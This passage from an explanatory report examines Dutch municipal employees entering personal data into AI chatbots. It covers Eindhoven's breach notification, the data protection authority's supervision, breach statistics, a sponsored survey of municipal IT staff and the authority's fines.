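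Amsterdam had acted eight months earlier, without a known breach of this kind. In February 2025 the city told staff to use only AI tools that it had found to comply with the law and its own policy, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam bans city workers from using Generative AI* (2025). Its concerns included data leaks, incorrect information, hate speech and propaganda. Staff could still use approved tools, despite the word "bans" in the headline, so the two cities ended up with similar rules.

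It is less clear what rules Eindhoven had before October 2025. Westhoeve uses the case to illustrate the risks of AI "without policy". If the city had no clear rule on chatbots, its notification is useful evidence on the open question of whether an employer without one has suffered a breach when staff enter personal data. Eindhoven judged that it had, but a cautious organisation may report an incident without being sure that it has to.

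### A city already under supervision

Eindhoven had good reason to be cautious. In the summer of 2022 the AP had warned it about its handling of personal data, and then found its improvement plan inadequate, according to Cursor's *Municipality of Eindhoven is not adequately protecting residents’ privacy*, an article on the website of the city's technical university. The AP wrote of "serious concerns" about compliance in all areas. The city had done privacy assessments late or not at all, and had failed to report data breaches on time.

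The AP stepped up its supervision of the city on 1 March 2023 and extended it in April 2024. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), a letter to the city's executive, sets out five indicators on which the AP followed the city's progress. They included data breaches, how long the city kept data and whether it carried out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), in which an organisation examines the privacy risks of a project before starting it.

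The AP's supervision did not stop staff from uploading youth care files two and a half years after it began, but it may be why the city found out. Because the city had to account to the AP for its data breaches, it had more reason than most to look for them, and this time it seems to have reported quickly. DPIAs were unlikely to catch the problem, because an organisation carries one out when it plans to introduce a system, and an employee can open ChatGPT in a browser without any such plan.

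Whether the stepped-up supervision was still running in October 2025 is unclear, as is whether the AP took any action over the uploads.

### Dozens of notifications among nearly 40,000

The AP gave its first rough indication of numbers in December 2025, when it told the financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that it had received dozens of AI-related breach notifications that year. In August 2024 it had mentioned only "several" recent reports. Comparing the two is a poor way to measure growth because the 2024 statement did not specify a period. "AI-related" may also cover more than staff entering data into chatbots, such as breaches caused by a fault in an AI system the employer had introduced.

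Organisations reported 25,694 breaches of all kinds to the AP in 2023, 37,839 in 2024 and 39,407 in 2025. If "dozens" means anything from 24 to 99, AI-related breaches made up between about 0.06% and 0.25% of the 2025 total. Cyberattacks caused 2,428 of that year's breaches, or about 6%, according to the AP's annual breach report, *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, published in July 2026.

Chatbots also cannot account for much of the growth in the total. Even 99 notifications would be a small part of the increase of 1,568 between 2024 and 2025, and the much larger increase of more than 12,000 the year before must have had other causes.

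Chatbot breaches almost certainly make up a larger share of incidents than of notifications, because they are unusually easy for employers to miss. Criminals who encrypt an organisation's files send a ransom note, but nothing alerts an employer when a chatbot summarises a file containing personal data. Eindhoven found its uploads by looking for them, and other employers would have to do the same to know whether they have breaches to report.

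Some employers that find such a breach will decide, perhaps wrongly, that it is too minor to report. In April 2024 the AP said that organisations underestimated the risk to the people concerned in seven out of ten cases, according to Dutch News' *Too many firms are not coming clean about hacking says watchdog* (2024). The article is about cyberattacks, where a criminal has the data. An employer that underestimates the danger of a hack seems even more likely to underestimate the danger of sending a file to a well-known software company. The count also excludes chatbot use that an employer's policy allows.

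The number of notifications is also a poor measure of how much data leaked. An employer can report a series of similar disclosures in one notification, and Eindhoven's covered thousands of files. At the rate of those 30 days, its staff would have uploaded more than 28,000 files in a year, all of which could count as one notification in the AP's annual total, the same as a single letter delivered to the wrong house. A few dozen notifications could therefore involve a handful of customers each, or many thousands of people in total.

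The *Datalekkenrapportage* does not settle this. Its theme is AI, but its AI chapter covers how cybercriminals can use the technology for fraud. Its summary of the year's figures gives the number of cyberattacks and mentions personal data that organisations accidentally put online, but has no figure for staff use of chatbots. It also discusses two large hacks, at the laboratory behind the national health screening programme and at the Public Prosecution Service.

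The AP's emphasis is understandable, because criminals intend to use the data they steal, and AI helps them write convincing messages to the victims. But unless the AP publishes a separate figure for chatbot breaches every year, using the same definition, nobody outside the AP can tell whether these breaches are becoming more common.

### How many employees use chatbots?

Surveys can fill some of this gap because they do not depend on employers discovering anything. One published four days before Eindhoven notified the AP found that 55% of municipal employees used AI tools at work, according to NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025). The polling firm Motivaction conducted it for Uniserver, a digital infrastructure company.

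The 55% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Motivaction surveyed IT decision-makers in municipalities, not the employees whose behaviour the figure describes. The 55% may be their estimate of the share of colleagues who used AI, or the share of respondents who said that colleagues in their municipality used it. The article also gives 55% as the share of municipalities that had an AI policy and supported staff with training. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have mixed up the two results between the survey and the headline. The article does not give the sample size or the wording of the questions.

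Even if the 55% figure were accurate, it would not measure data breaches. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a text about bin collection counts as a user, just like one who uploads a youth care record. Estimating the number of breaches would require surveying employees about what they enter, into which service and whether their employer allows it. Some would probably not answer the last question honestly.

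The survey is more useful on what the IT decision-makers themselves knew and feared, since they could answer that directly. Ninety per cent worried about data leaks and inadequate security. Some 63% said they did not know how AI tools handled the data of citizens and the organisation, and 81% doubted whether AI use in their municipality complied sufficiently with the law. These are the people who choose and secure a municipality's software, so if they do not know how the tools handle data, a social worker using one to summarise a report is unlikely to know either.

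Uniserver had an interest in such answers because it sells private AI on secure Dutch infrastructure. It used the results to advise municipalities to choose this over AI from third parties. That does not make the figures false, and the Eindhoven case soon showed that the worry was justified. But a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Of the respondents, 64% also said they wanted to add AI guidelines to their policy by the next year, which suggests that many municipalities were already working on the problem.

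Surveys about chatbots and blocks on chatbot websites may miss data that staff send by other routes. In February 2026, NL Times reported that a professor in Eindhoven was being criticised for sending student data to OpenAI through a self-developed tool. Such software can send data to an AI company without anyone opening a chatbot, and its users may not realise that the company is involved.

### Has the AP fined anyone?

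It is unclear whether the AP has fined any employer because staff entered personal data into a chatbot. But in February 2026 it published fines for ten municipalities over a different violation, their unlawful use of information about Muslims. The decision on Delft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026), is dated 3 February and concerns personal data in an analysis of the local Islamic community.

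In Delft the AP held the municipal executive responsible for its own use of the data. A fine is harder to justify for a chatbot breach, because the employee may have acted against the employer's wishes. The AP would need to show that the employer itself had failed in its duties, for instance by not taking reasonable security measures. It would be easier to justify fining an employer that hides a breach. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons warned after the 2024 statement that failing to notify the AP can lead to a fine.

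Fining employers that come forward could also discourage others from doing so, and the AP relies on employers to learn about these breaches. If Eindhoven had received a large fine soon after reporting its own staff's uploads, other municipalities might have been less willing to analyse their internet traffic. But an employer that the AP has repeatedly warned about its data protection has less claim to leniency, and Eindhoven had received such warnings since 2022.
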